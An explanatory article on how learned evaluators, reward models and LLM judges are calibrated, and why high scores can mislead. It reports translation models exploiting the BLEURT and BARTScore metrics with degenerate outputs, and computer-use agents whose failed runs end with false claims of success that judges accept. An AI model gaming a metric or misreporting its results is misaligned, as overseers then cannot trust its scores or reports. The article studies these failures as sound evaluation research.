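# Calibration of learned automatic evaluators: when a high score does not mean a good response

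## What learned evaluators do and what calibration means

A learned evaluator is a model that scores text in place of a human reader. Given a question and an answer, or a sentence and its translation, it predicts the score a person would give. Developers use these models because human ratings are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures mostly count the words a text shares with a reference text. BLEU, the best known of these measures, penalises good answers that use different words. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a suggestion to see a movie. "Nah, let's do something active" is a sensible reply, but BLEU gives it a low score because it shares no words with the reference reply, which is about a film on Turing.

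Developers use evaluator scores to compare systems, decide whether to show an answer to a user, choose among several drafts, and train language models. All of these uses assume that a score gives some information about quality. Calibration is how closely the scores themselves match average human judgement, which is different from whether they rank outputs in the same order as people do.

### Three ways to build an evaluator

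The most direct method is to collect human ratings and fit a model to them. Lowe and colleagues did this for dialogue. They took conversations from Twitter, gathered replies from three programs and from people, and paid crowd workers to rate how appropriate each reply was on a scale from 1 to 5. This gave them 4,104 replies with one rating each. Their evaluator, ADEM, converts the conversation so far, a reference reply and the candidate reply into vectors c, r and r̂, and computes

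score = (cᵀM r̂ + rᵀN r̂ − α) / β

The constants α and β put the initial scores between 1 and 5. Training then adjusts the matrices M and N to minimise the squared difference between score and rating, plus a small penalty on large weights. On 616 held-out replies, ADEM's scores had a correlation of 0.436 with the human ratings, a large improvement on the weak baseline of 0.120 for a version of BLEU. A straight-line fit on ADEM's score still accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the ratings (0.436 squared is 0.19).

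Training an evaluator to minimize squared error pushes it toward calibration. If it must give one score to a group of outputs that it cannot tell apart, the score with the lowest squared error is the group's average human score. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (Delong and Wüthrich, 2026) describes the family of losses with this property, which also includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence used for probabilities. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the evaluator should therefore be close to calibrated on text like its training text, but this argument does not cover other text.

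In mathematics and code, the label often comes from a correctness check instead of a rating. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes outcome reward models, which learn from solutions labelled right or wrong and output a probability that the final answer is right. Like ADEM, they have an absolute target for each output.

Most reward models for chat have no such target. People find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to put a number on either, so developers collect comparisons: one prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a human choice between them. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, links these choices to scores r:

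P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y chosen) − r(x, y rejected)) over the collected pairs, which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's.

Adding a quantity f(x), which may differ from prompt to prompt, to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp f(x), which cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states as a lemma that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences. Suppose a reward model gives two poems written for one prompt 1.2 and 0.2, and two programs written for another prompt 3.0 and 1.0. It predicts that people prefer the first poem 73 percent of the time and the first program 88 percent of the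 time. Adding 50 to both poems' scores changes neither prediction, but the worse poem now far outscores the better program. No number of comparisons within prompts can distinguish the original scores from the shifted ones. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point about poems and code, that a comparison of their scores has no grounding if annotators never compared one with the other.

The zero point is therefore a convention. For the reward model behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following system, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the team then shifted all scores by a constant so that answers written by the labelers averaged zero. Because the constant is the same for every prompt, it does not correct the arbitrary offsets that training gives individual prompts. *From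 Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

The offsets can carry information about response quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, pooled 1,512 responses to 378 prompts, four to each prompt, and used each of six reward models to keep the top-scoring 30 percent of the pool. On a helpfulness scale of 0 to 4, the kept responses averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then estimated each prompt's average score from separate reference responses and subtracted it, which leaves every ranking within a prompt intact. The quality of the kept set fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Three of the six had been trained on pairwise preferences, so their offsets contained some information about quality across prompts even though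 the Bradley–Terry loss leaves those offsets free. This is not guaranteed for any particular model, so a user would have to check it against labels.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that a developer prompts to grade responses. It needs no training on ratings or pairs. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, divide such a prompt into instructions, scoring criteria, the aspect to grade (such as fluency), an output format and the text itself. They complain that many prompts omit the criteria and give only a range such as 0–100. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) distinguishes three formats, in which the judge rates one response on a fixed scale, chooses between two, or ranks a whole list. Only the rating format gives a score for a single response, and nothing in the procedure ties that score to how people use the scale. If the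 model generates an 8 out of 10, only testing can show whether people would also give an 8, and the result can change with the prompt's wording.

These methods come from research communities that have had little to do with each other. Work on trained metrics grew out of machine translation and summarisation, while work on reward models grew out of reinforcement learning. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, sampled up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025, sorted their citations by keyword, and found that citations between fields made up fewer than 10 percent of the total. Keywords are a crude instrument, but Gehrmann also gives a concrete case. A benchmark asked reward models which of two similar translations people had rated higher, and its creators concluded that the hard cases call for more sophisticated methods. They had not tried any translation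 metric. CometKiwi, a metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, picked correctly 86 percent of the time for English into Chinese, where GPT-4o managed 80. (From Chinese into English it lost badly, 59 to 77.)

The split hinders work on calibration. Gehrmann notes that metric researchers already know their scores are poorly calibrated in many cases, while reward-model benchmarks mostly do not test for calibration. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), for instance, mainly measures how often a reward model gives its highest score to the one right response out of four. A model could get every such item right even if its scores could not be compared across prompts.

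### Measuring calibration

Write H for the human score of an output and S for the evaluator's score. The evaluator is calibrated if, for every value s that it gives,

E[H | S = s] = s

Checking this for s = 4 means averaging the human scores of all the outputs that received a 4. The average should be 4, and at every other value it should likewise match the evaluator's score. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) describes a calibrated prediction as one that a user can take "at face value". The condition applies only to averages, so half of the outputs with a 4 may deserve a 5 and the other half a 3. Calibration also depends on the collection of outputs, so an evaluator that is calibrated on news summaries may well be miscalibrated on summaries of contracts.

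A calibration curve shows at which scores an evaluator is calibrated. In an invented example, ten responses each have an evaluator score and a human score from 1 to 5. We sort the responses by evaluator score, group them in order into bins of two, and average both scores within each bin.

| Bin | Evaluator scores | Human scores | Mean evaluator score | Mean human score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
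| 1 | 1.4, 1.6 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 2.2, 2.4 | 2, 3 | 2.3 | 2.5 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 2.9, 3.1 | 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 3.6, 3.8 | 4, 3 | 3.7 | 3.5 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 4.5, 4.7 | 5, 2 | 4.6 | 3.5 | +1.1 |

The curve plots the mean human score of each bin against its mean evaluator score. For a calibrated evaluator, all the points lie on the diagonal. Here the first four points lie close to it and the last falls well below, so the evaluator overrates the responses it scores highest. The binned calibration error is the average size of the gap, with each bin weighted by the number of items in it: (0 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.2 + 1.1) / 5 = 0.30.

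The error of 0.30 is an average over the whole range, so it hides a gap of more than one point where the scores are highest. It also depends on how the responses are binned. With all ten in one bin, the error drops to 0.22 because gaps in opposite directions cancel, and with each response in its own bin, it rises to 0.62 because the noise in single human ratings then counts as miscalibration. Two responses are also far too few for a bin, since the error would be 0.10 if people had rated the last response 4 instead of 2.

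Gneiting and Resin avoid hand-picked bins by using isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never goes down. The results are stable and reproducible. The drawback for evaluators is that the curve will show a flat stretch where the human score declines as the evaluator's score rises.

All of this assumes that S and H share a scale. A Bradley–Terry score of 2.7 does not correspond to any human rating, so the definition does not apply to it directly. We can still plot the average human score for each tenth of the evaluator's scores, from lowest to highest. Or we can recalibrate by using a small labelled sample to fit a map from evaluator scores to human scores. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) compares several such maps for LLM judges and leaves the judges unchanged.

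### Calibrated and useless, miscalibrated and useful

Suppose people rate five responses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. One evaluator gives every response a 3. The human ratings also average 3, so this evaluator is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone tell which responses are good. Another evaluator gives the same responses 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Every score is two points too high, so this evaluator is miscalibrated throughout, but it ranks all five responses correctly.

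What the constant evaluator lacks is discrimination, the ability to score better outputs above worse ones. A result from weather forecasting, due to Allan Murphy, separates the two properties:

mean squared error = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared distance between each score s and the mean human score of the outputs that received s. Discrimination is the variance of those mean human scores. Uncertainty is the variance of the human scores, which no evaluator can change. (*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the version for yes-or-no labels, where the traditional names are reliability, resolution and uncertainty.) For the constant evaluator the sum is 0 − 0 + 2 = 2, and for the shifted one it is 4 − 2 + 2 = 4. The constant evaluator has the lower squared error even though its scores can't distinguish good outputs from bad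 ones. No adjustment of its scores can fix that, whereas subtracting 2 from every score would make the shifted evaluator perfect. Murphy's discrimination term is also at its maximum for an evaluator that ranks everything exactly backwards, so it helps to report a rank correlation next to it.

Most papers report correlation, which does not detect miscalibration of the shifted kind. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive number, does not change the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, and a rank correlation stays the same under any transformation that preserves order. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two small LLM judges with human ratings. LLaMA-3-8B had a correlation of 0.275 and scored 23.04 points too high on average, while Qwen2.5-7B had a correlation of 0.340 and scored 9.54 points too high. Subtracting 23.04 from every LLaMA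 score would remove the average excess but leave the correlation at 0.275. The study's confidence intervals for the two correlations overlap heavily, so there is little reason to think that one judge ranks better than the other. The intervals for the average size of the error do not overlap, and Qwen is clearly closer to the human scale on that measure.

### Other meanings of the word

Machine-learning papers often use "calibration" to mean that a stated confidence matches how often the prediction is right. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) has judges score two responses and converts the gap between the scores into a probability that people would prefer the same response. It then sorts these probabilities into ten bins with equal numbers of comparisons and checks each bin against the actual rate of agreement. The arithmetic is the same as in the table above, but it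 is applied to the judge's confidence rather than its quality scores. A judge that is right in 70 percent of the cases where its probability is 70 percent has well-calibrated confidence, but both responses may still be terrible. Similarly, a Bradley–Terry model can predict preferences with accurate probabilities even though its individual scores have no absolute meaning. For outcome reward models, the two kinds of calibration are the same because the quality score is the probability that the response is correct.

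Some papers use "calibration" more loosely, to mean any tuning of an evaluator to human ratings. Liu and colleagues "calibrate" GPT-4 by having it draft and revise scoring criteria, then keeping the criteria whose scores correlate best with expert labels. On one set of news summaries, this raised the average rank correlation from 0.578 to 0.638. *MetaMetrics* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2024) "calibrates" by weighting existing metrics so that the combination agrees best with human rankings. Both procedures improve discrimination, but because they optimise correlation, neither ensures that a response scored 4 has the quality a 4 is meant to indicate.

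Some papers use "calibration" to mean discrimination. *PRECISE* (2026), which uses LLM judges to assess search results, describes an ideally calibrated judge as one that gives relevant documents scores near 1 and irrelevant ones scores near 0. A judge that gave 0.7 to a group of documents of which 70 percent were relevant would fail that test, although it meets the definition of calibration exactly. Malik and colleagues call a reward model well calibrated if it gives nearly equal scores to equally valid answers, such as "red" and "green" for a colour of the rainbow. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) is more careful and treats alignment with human ratings and calibration of the judge's probabilities as separate goals with separate measures.

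### Three uses of a score

How much miscalibration matters depends on what someone does with the score.

Averaging scores to measure how good a chatbot or translator is overall requires only that the errors cancel across many outputs, but often they don't. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a judge which passes some wrong answers and fails some right ones gives a biased system score. If a judge accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, a system that is right half the time appears to be right 60 percent of the time, and one that is right 80 percent of the time appears to be right 78 percent of the time. The judge ranks the two systems correctly, but the gap between their scores is 18 points when the true gap is 30.

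Accepting or rejecting a single output requires a more reliable score, because errors can't average out across many outputs. Scores near the cut-off have to reflect the quality they appear to, and a given score has to reflect the same quality for every prompt. In the ten-response example, a rule that releases every response scored 4.5 or higher would release two, one of which people rated 2.

Only the order of the scores matters when choosing among several candidates for the same prompt. An offset shared by all the candidates therefore doesn't affect the choice, and neither does any correction that preserves order. The evaluator that scores two points too high still picks the best response every time, while the calibrated evaluator that always gives a score of 3 can only pick at random.

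A change to an evaluator can improve it for one of these uses and make it worse for another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched pairs of small reward models on the same data, but only one model in each pair learned from the average rating of each prompt's responses. At the larger of two sizes, the models without the averages ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better (76.1 percent of response pairs correct, against 75.3). But when the models had to select the best 30 percent of responses across all prompts, those with the averages chose a set that people had rated 0.118 points higher, so a developer who chose between them by ranking accuracy alone would have filtered the data with the worse model.

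## High scores for poor outputs

In the ten-response example, the response with the highest evaluator score, 4.7, had a human score of only 2. This is a false high score, meaning a score near the top of the evaluator's range for an output that people rate as poor. False high scores can do harm even when they are too rare to raise the average error much, because developers choose high-scoring outputs to release to users or keep as training data.

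The share of poor outputs that score high describes how the evaluator behaves on a given kind of text. Users of the scores are affected by a different rate, the share of high-scoring outputs that are poor, which also depends on how common poor outputs were among those scored.

False high scores have several causes, which often occur together. An evaluator learns whatever separates good from bad in its training examples, so if the bad examples are easy to spot, it learns to spot only easy ones. Surface features such as fluency, shared vocabulary or a confident tone often correlate with quality in the training data, so the evaluator may reward them even in poor responses. The evaluator also hasn't been trained to match human scores on text unlike its training data.

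### ADEM and its re-test

ADEM, a dialogue evaluator from 2017, is an early and well-documented case. Lowe and colleagues designed it to give higher scores to candidate replies whose vectors, after a linear projection, resemble those of the conversation and the reference reply. People tend to rate short replies higher because they are often generic and fit many conversations, so the team also rebalanced the training examples to stop ADEM from using length to predict the rating.

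In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested ADEM on Twitter conversations whose replies had an average human rating of 4 or higher out of 5. They then replaced the replies with altered or irrelevant ones.

| Reply given to ADEM | Mean ADEM score |
|---|---|
| Human-approved reply | 2.75 |
| The same reply with its words in reverse order | 2.75 |
| The same reply with its words jumbled | 2.73 |
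| Reply from a barely trained dialogue program | 2.64 |
| The conversation repeated back | 3.03 |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 |

The researchers thought a reply that repeated the conversation back should earn a 1, but such replies scored higher on average than the ones people had approved. The stock reply "fantastic! how are you?" scored higher than the approved reply in 86.93 percent of conversations.

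ADEM's formula, (cᵀM r̂ + rᵀN r̂ − α) / β, helps to explain this. For any one conversation, the vectors c and r are fixed and only the candidate's vector r̂ varies, so the score reduces to

score = aᵀr̂ − b, where a = (Mᵀc + Nᵀr) / β and b = α / β

A reply's score depends only on its position along the direction a. A reply far along that direction scores high even if it makes no sense, and a copy of the conversation has a good chance of scoring high because the formula rewards resemblance to c. The researchers also found that the vectors of 200,000 replies bunched together, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 to their mean, which limits how much the scores can differ. They attribute this to the formula's multiplicative form, but they did not train an alternative to test that explanation. The scores would bunch somewhat anyway, because training on squared error pulls them towards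 the average whenever a model cannot distinguish good replies from bad.

The team then searched 470,000 customer-service tweets for the reply that ADEM scored highest in each conversation. An exhaustive search found replies with an average score of 3.93, and a faster approximate search reached 3.62. ADEM's scores for the approved replies averaged 2.75 with a standard deviation of only 0.34, so 3.93 is exceptionally high. Across 250 samples, annotators gave the top-scoring replies an average of 1.9. In one conversation, a speaker mentions getting over a cold. ADEM gave 2.9 to a reply that hoped the cold would clear up soon, which people rated 5, and 3.9 to a reply that offered an autographed item for sale, which people rated 1.

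A search like this is designed to turn up errors, so it can't show how often ADEM misjudges ordinary replies. Most customer-service tweets also don't fit a random conversation. But with 470,000 replies to score, a good evaluator should have ranked something passable highest, even if only a polite generic remark. ADEM's highest scores were not evidence of quality, even though its scores had a correlation of 0.436 with human ratings on its original test set.

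### Bad examples that are too easy

ADEM learned from human ratings, including ratings of poor replies. Many other dialogue evaluators are trained without such ratings, which are expensive to collect. Their developers take a real conversation, treat its actual next line as a good reply, and treat a random line from another conversation as a bad one. This gives them as many bad examples as they want, but most are off topic, so a model can reject them by checking whether the reply matches the conversation's topic.

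*Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced DailyDialog++, a dataset built to find out how much this matters. It has five relevant replies for each of 19,071 conversations. For 11,429 of these, annotators also wrote five irrelevant replies that borrow words or themes from the conversation. In one conversation, a speaker calls push-ups "a piece of cake", and one of the irrelevant replies offers the other person a piece of cake before the gym.

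The researchers also trained their own evaluator, DEB, on 727 million pairs of Reddit comments and replies and then on DailyDialog++. They tested it on sets with equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant replies, where random guessing would be 50 percent accurate.

| Irrelevant replies used in the last training stage | Accuracy against random replies | Accuracy against adversarial replies |
|---|---|---|
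| Random | 88.29% | 66.75% |
| Adversarial | 86.24% | 82.04% |
| Both | 88.67% | 92.65% |

After training on random replies alone, DEB accepted about 88 percent of the relevant replies. Together with the accuracies in the first row, this implies that it also accepted about 11 percent of the random replies and 54 percent of the adversarial ones. DEB seldom gives scores far from 0 or 1, so these wrongly accepted replies generally scored close to 1.

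More data of the same easy kind barely helped against adversarial replies. Training on Reddit data, which also used random replies as bad examples, raised accuracy against random replies from 72.65 to 84.16 percent, but accuracy against adversarial replies rose only from 58.10 to 59.82 percent. Training on harder examples helped a great deal, as the last row shows.

That 92.65 percent probably overstates how well DEB judges relevance, however. The annotators' irrelevant replies average 13.8 words and the relevant ones 10.1, so a model can use length to help tell them apart. Another evaluator in the study, BERT+DNN, was trained on adversarial replies alone. It was right 87.67 percent of the time against those replies but only 60.49 percent against random ones, which are easier for a person to reject. It had apparently learned much more about how annotators write bad replies than about whether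 a reply fits the conversation.

### Translations that fool a metric

Searching a fixed list, as the ADEM re-test did, can only find errors that happen to be on the list. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, instead trained translation models to produce text that a metric scores highly. They began with ordinary translation models and fine-tuned them by minimum risk training. For each source sentence x with reference translation y, the model proposes twelve candidates ŷ, and training lowers

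risk = Σ P(ŷ | x) Δ(ŷ, y)

where Δ is large when the metric gives the candidate a low score. The model thus shifts probability towards whatever the metric prefers. If the metric is sound, translations improve.

For English into German, the researchers used BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings to score a translation against a reference. The BLEURT score rose by 15 percent, while BLEU fell to zero and the score from COMET, another learned metric, went from positive to negative. At its highest BLEURT score, the model translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences with the same rambling German remark about a hotel's good location and helpful staff, and 386 more with a version that differed by one capital letter. BLEURT gave the hotel remark 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against a reference that wished for sunshine.

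BARTScore, which rates a text by how probable a language model finds it, failed differently. A German-to-English model trained on it produced long strings of "Mallorca!" regardless of the source sentence. Repetition is easy to predict, so a metric based on probability gives it high scores. The hotel remark seems to come from the data. The researchers found many hotel reviews in the English–German training corpus and suspect that BLEURT's training material, part of which derives from such corpora, made it less likely to penalize them. The similarity of the texts supports this explanation but doesn't test it directly.

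Not every learned metric caused a collapse. Training on COMET or a related metric, UniTE, kept scores on most of the other learned metrics steady or raised them, and training on BLEURT caused no collapse for translation into English. Combining metrics or adding the ordinary word-by-word translation loss also made training more robust. So a metric may be safe to optimise for one language pair but not for another, and we can't tell which from its correlation with human ratings.

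*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) examines translations that nobody had optimised. The team had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini translate twenty passages by Galen, a second-century Greek physician, and specialists marked every error in the 60 results. A translation's score is 100 minus its penalty points per hundred words, with 1 point for each minor error, 5 for each major one and 25 for each critical one.

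All three models did poorly at translating two passages from a work on drug recipes. The specialists gave these passages a mean score of 33.8, compared with 91.4 for the rest of the work. (The study reports the difference as 56.7 points, but these means differ by 57.6.) COMET's score fell only from 77.3 to 72.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, which the study describes as a 4.8% dip. ChatGPT's translation of one passage contained thirteen critical errors, and the specialists gave it 0, but COMET gave it 73.3. Gemini's translation of the other received 25.2 from the specialists and 75.6 from COMET.

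A COMET score of 73 is not especially high in general, but it is misleading here because sound translations from the same work average 77. From those scores, a reader has no reason to suspect that one text is usable and the other worthless. COMET partly preserved the specialists' ranking, with a correlation of 0.62 on this work, but its scores did not show how large the difference in quality was.

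COMET made these errors even though it had both the Greek source and an expert's English translation for comparison. About 42 percent of the vocabulary in the two failed passages was rare or absent in a large corpus of ancient Greek, compared with 19 percent in the rest of the work. The rare vocabulary explains the translators' failures well, although the pattern depends heavily on two passages. It may also explain COMET's failure, since COMET was trained on modern text and may score a fluent invention above a faithful translation. The study raises this possibility but does not test it.

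### LLM judges that accept too much

An LLM judge is trained on far more text than BLEURT or COMET, so it should have less trouble with unfamiliar text. It is typically too lenient, accepting outputs that people reject. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) had language models mark answers to trivia questions as correct or incorrect, with the reference answers in view. It estimated the probability that each judge could identify the right verdict, and the probability that it would say "correct" when it couldn't. For GPT-4 these were 0.87 and 0.69, which means it would accept about 9 percent of wrong answers (0.13 × 0.69) and reject about 4 percent of right ones. The second probability was 0.90 for Llama-3 70B and 0.99 for Llama-2 70B. Llama-2 70B also accepted many answers that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure".

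GPT-4's leniency depended on the kind of error. It caught 98.3 percent of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9 percent of answers that were too vague. The study's example of a vague answer is a list of Tudor monarchs that gives "Edward" and "Mary" without their numbers. Many human quizmasters would accept that answer, so part of the gap may reflect strict marking instructions.

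The fault is much larger where no reference answer exists. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had fourteen language models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged the feedback from all fourteen. Human experts labelled every comment from six of the models as valid or invalid. Invalid comments gave wrong advice or referred to code the student had not written.

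Most judges accepted more than 96 percent of the valid comments but typically rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments, at 53.5 percent, but also accepted the fewest valid ones, at 83.8 percent.

This does not show up in overall accuracy because only about 7.5 percent of the comments were invalid. A judge that accepts 96 percent of valid comments and rejects 25 percent of invalid ones is right 0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25 = 91 percent of the time. A program that labels every comment valid would be right 92.5 percent of the time.

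### What a "valid" verdict is worth

These two rates also determine how far to trust a single verdict. Let p be the share of outputs that are valid. A judge with rates of 96 and 25 percent passes 0.96p of all outputs correctly and 0.75(1 − p) wrongly, so

P(valid | judge says "valid") = 0.96p / [0.96p + 0.75(1 − p)]

If half of the outputs are valid, this is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.375), or 56 percent. If four fifths are valid, it is 0.768 / (0.768 + 0.15), or 84 percent.

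| Share of outputs that are valid | "Valid" verdicts that are right | "Invalid" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 96% |
| 50% | 56% | 86% |
| 80% | 84% | 61% |
| 92.5% | 94% | 34% |

A "valid" verdict should hardly change a user's belief that an output is valid, because it multiplies the odds of validity by only 0.96 / 0.75 = 1.28, whatever they were before. When 92.5 percent of outputs are valid, the judge's approvals are correct 94 percent of the time, but almost all of that accuracy comes from the models that wrote the outputs. If the same judge evaluated a weaker model with only 20 percent valid outputs, about three quarters of its approvals would be wrong.

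A rejection is more informative than a high score, especially when bad outputs are common. When bad outputs are rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces more mistaken rejections than correct ones. If 92.5 percent of outputs are valid, two thirds of rejections are mistaken.

### Vetoes and regression

Jain and colleagues tried two ways to correct for the bias when estimating what share of each model's comments is valid. They measured success by the largest error across the six models with human labels. This error was 17.6 percentage points for the worst single judge and 14.8 points for a majority vote of all fourteen judges. The majority vote's error fell to 4.8 points after the team repaired many of the missing or misformatted verdicts.

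Since the judges lean towards acceptance, the researchers introduced a minority veto, which counts a comment as invalid if at least four of the fourteen judges call it invalid. They chose the threshold of four using the human labels. The veto cut the largest error to 2.8 points and accepted 95.5 percent of valid comments. But it still caught only 30.9 percent of invalid ones, compared with 19.2 percent for the majority vote.

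The estimate can be accurate even though the veto accepts many invalid comments, because opposite errors cancel. With 92.5 percent of comments valid, the veto wrongly rejects 4.2 percent of all comments and wrongly accepts 5.2 percent, so the estimated share is only one percentage point too high. If the error rates within valid and invalid comments stayed the same for a model with half of its comments valid, the veto would pass 82 percent of them, so a threshold that works for good models could badly overrate a poor one.

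The regression method models the errors directly. If model i produces a share gᵢ of valid comments, and judge j accepts a share vⱼ⁺ of valid comments and rejects a share vⱼ⁻ of invalid ones, then the judge should pass

Pᵢⱼ = gᵢ vⱼ⁺ + (1 − gᵢ)(1 − vⱼ⁻)

of that model's comments. Fourteen models and fourteen judges give 196 observed pass rates and 42 unknowns. The researchers fit the unknowns to the pass rates, with penalties that hold the fit close to human labels wherever these exist. Without any human labels the largest error was 15.8 points, because the judges' shared leniency looks just like good feedback. Labels for one model's comments brought the regression level with the veto, and labels for five models cut the error to 1.2 points.

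That last figure comes from leaving out one of the six labelled models at a time, and between 86.5 and 95.4 percent of each model's comments were valid. The method also assumes that a judge's two rates are the same for every model it assesses, which may not be true for a model that makes subtler mistakes. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on judges of agents that carry out transactions, similarly recommends using measured miss rates to correct reported quality, rather than only reporting them alongside it.

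Neither method identifies all the bad comments. All fourteen judges accepted about 26 percent of the invalid ones, so no voting rule could have caught those. Judges often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that a specialised decision model made on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Three LLM judges repeated the wrong verdict 55.8 percent of the time, about twice the 27.5 percent expected if their errors were independent.

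### Judges in 2026

Newer judges miss fewer bad outputs, but most still err towards acceptance. The clearest comparison of older and newer judges on one task is *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which recorded 1,019 runs of AI agents operating computers and phones. People decided whether each run had completed its task, and 27 models then judged the runs from the agent's actions, its reasoning and the last five screenshots.

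GPT-4o, a model from 2024, caught 69.0 percent of the failed runs and accepted 96.8 percent of the successful ones. Claude Opus 4.8 caught more of the failed runs (88.9 percent) but accepted fewer of the successful ones (91.1 percent). If half of the runs had succeeded, a "success" verdict would be right 76 percent of the time from GPT-4o and 89 percent of the time from Opus 4.8.

On a harder subset of 284 runs, drawn mostly from those on which the human annotators had disagreed, GPT-4o caught 17.2 percent of failures and Opus 4.8 caught 69.7 percent. But Opus 4.8's overall accuracy on this subset was also 69.7 percent, no better than that of a judge that rejects everything. Across all judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one.

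Sun and colleagues attribute the bias to the agent's account of its work. A failed run often ends with a claim of success, and judges seem to give such text more weight than the screenshots. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7 percent of verdicts. Changing the screenshots altered only 5 to 7 percent, no more than running the same judge twice. Removing the reasoning but keeping the actions changed 11.6 percent, so judges rely on the record of actions as well as the agent's claims. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a false claim at the end.

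*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) supports an explanation that doesn't depend on such claims. It tested whether judges can tell real successes from runs that only appear successful. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, no combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving the judge the full task specification didn't help. Judges also rated agents that openly failed lower than agents that failed while appearing to succeed. They also did poorly on a second benchmark, where agents write no closing message. The study's explanation is that judges take a long, complex series of actions as a sign that the task is complete, even if none of the actions made the required change. The judges named in these results, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, are older than the best ones in *OSReward*, so current models may score above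 0.65.

Judges do much better when they have a correct answer to compare against. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten recent models 600 answers to very difficult questions, along with the reference answers. On average, the judges were right 96.5 percent of the time. But for 553 of the 600 items, the verdict counted as right was the one that at least 90 percent of the judge configurations had given. If nearly all judges wrongly accepted an answer, their verdict would be counted as right, so the study can't detect the kind of shared leniency that Jain and colleagues found.

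Its results on the direction of the remaining errors are more informative. With a minimal prompt, 81.3 percent of the errors were wrong acceptances. With a long prompt that included detailed marking rules and examples, the share fell to 52.4 percent, although overall accuracy hardly changed. The choice of judge mattered even more. On items where the judges almost all agreed, every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a wrong acceptance, while none of GPT-5.5's were. The answers came from another Gemini model, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may have accepted some wrong answers because a related model wrote them.

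Other tests from 2026 mostly also find that judges accept bad responses more often than they reject good ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60 to 65 percent of the errors made by the three best small judges were acceptances of wrong answers. *UDHRBench* (2026) asked judges whether responses violated human rights. Grok, Gemini and Fanar all missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses, in Fanar's case by as much as twenty to one. A fourth judge showed the opposite pattern under every prompt. A developer therefore has to measure both error rates for the particular judge, prompt and task before tightening the threshold, because the judge may not be lenient.

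## Scores that stop rising when outputs are good

A judge that is too lenient can also fail to distinguish good outputs from one another. If every acceptable answer scores 9 or 10, a developer can't use the scores to find the best one. The problem grows as language models improve, because more of their outputs get these scores.

Saturation is the loss of differences in an evaluator's score above some level of human-rated quality. With H for the human score and S for the evaluator's score, an evaluator saturates when the curve

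E[S | H = h]

is flat or nearly flat above some value of h. To draw the curve, we group outputs by human score and average the evaluator's scores in each group. Suppose outputs that people rate 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have average evaluator scores of 1.3, 2.4, 3.9, 4.5 and 4.5. This evaluator separates poor outputs from fair ones, but it can't tell a 4 from a 5.

Saturation, where scores stop rising among good outputs, is a different fault from a false high score, which is a high score given to a poor output. An evaluator can have either fault without the other.

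A calibrated evaluator can saturate too. Suppose humans score equal numbers of outputs 4 and 5, and the evaluator gives 4.5 to all of these outputs and to no others. The outputs it scores 4.5 then have an average human score of 4.5, as calibration requires, but its scores can't be used to tell the 5s from the 4s.

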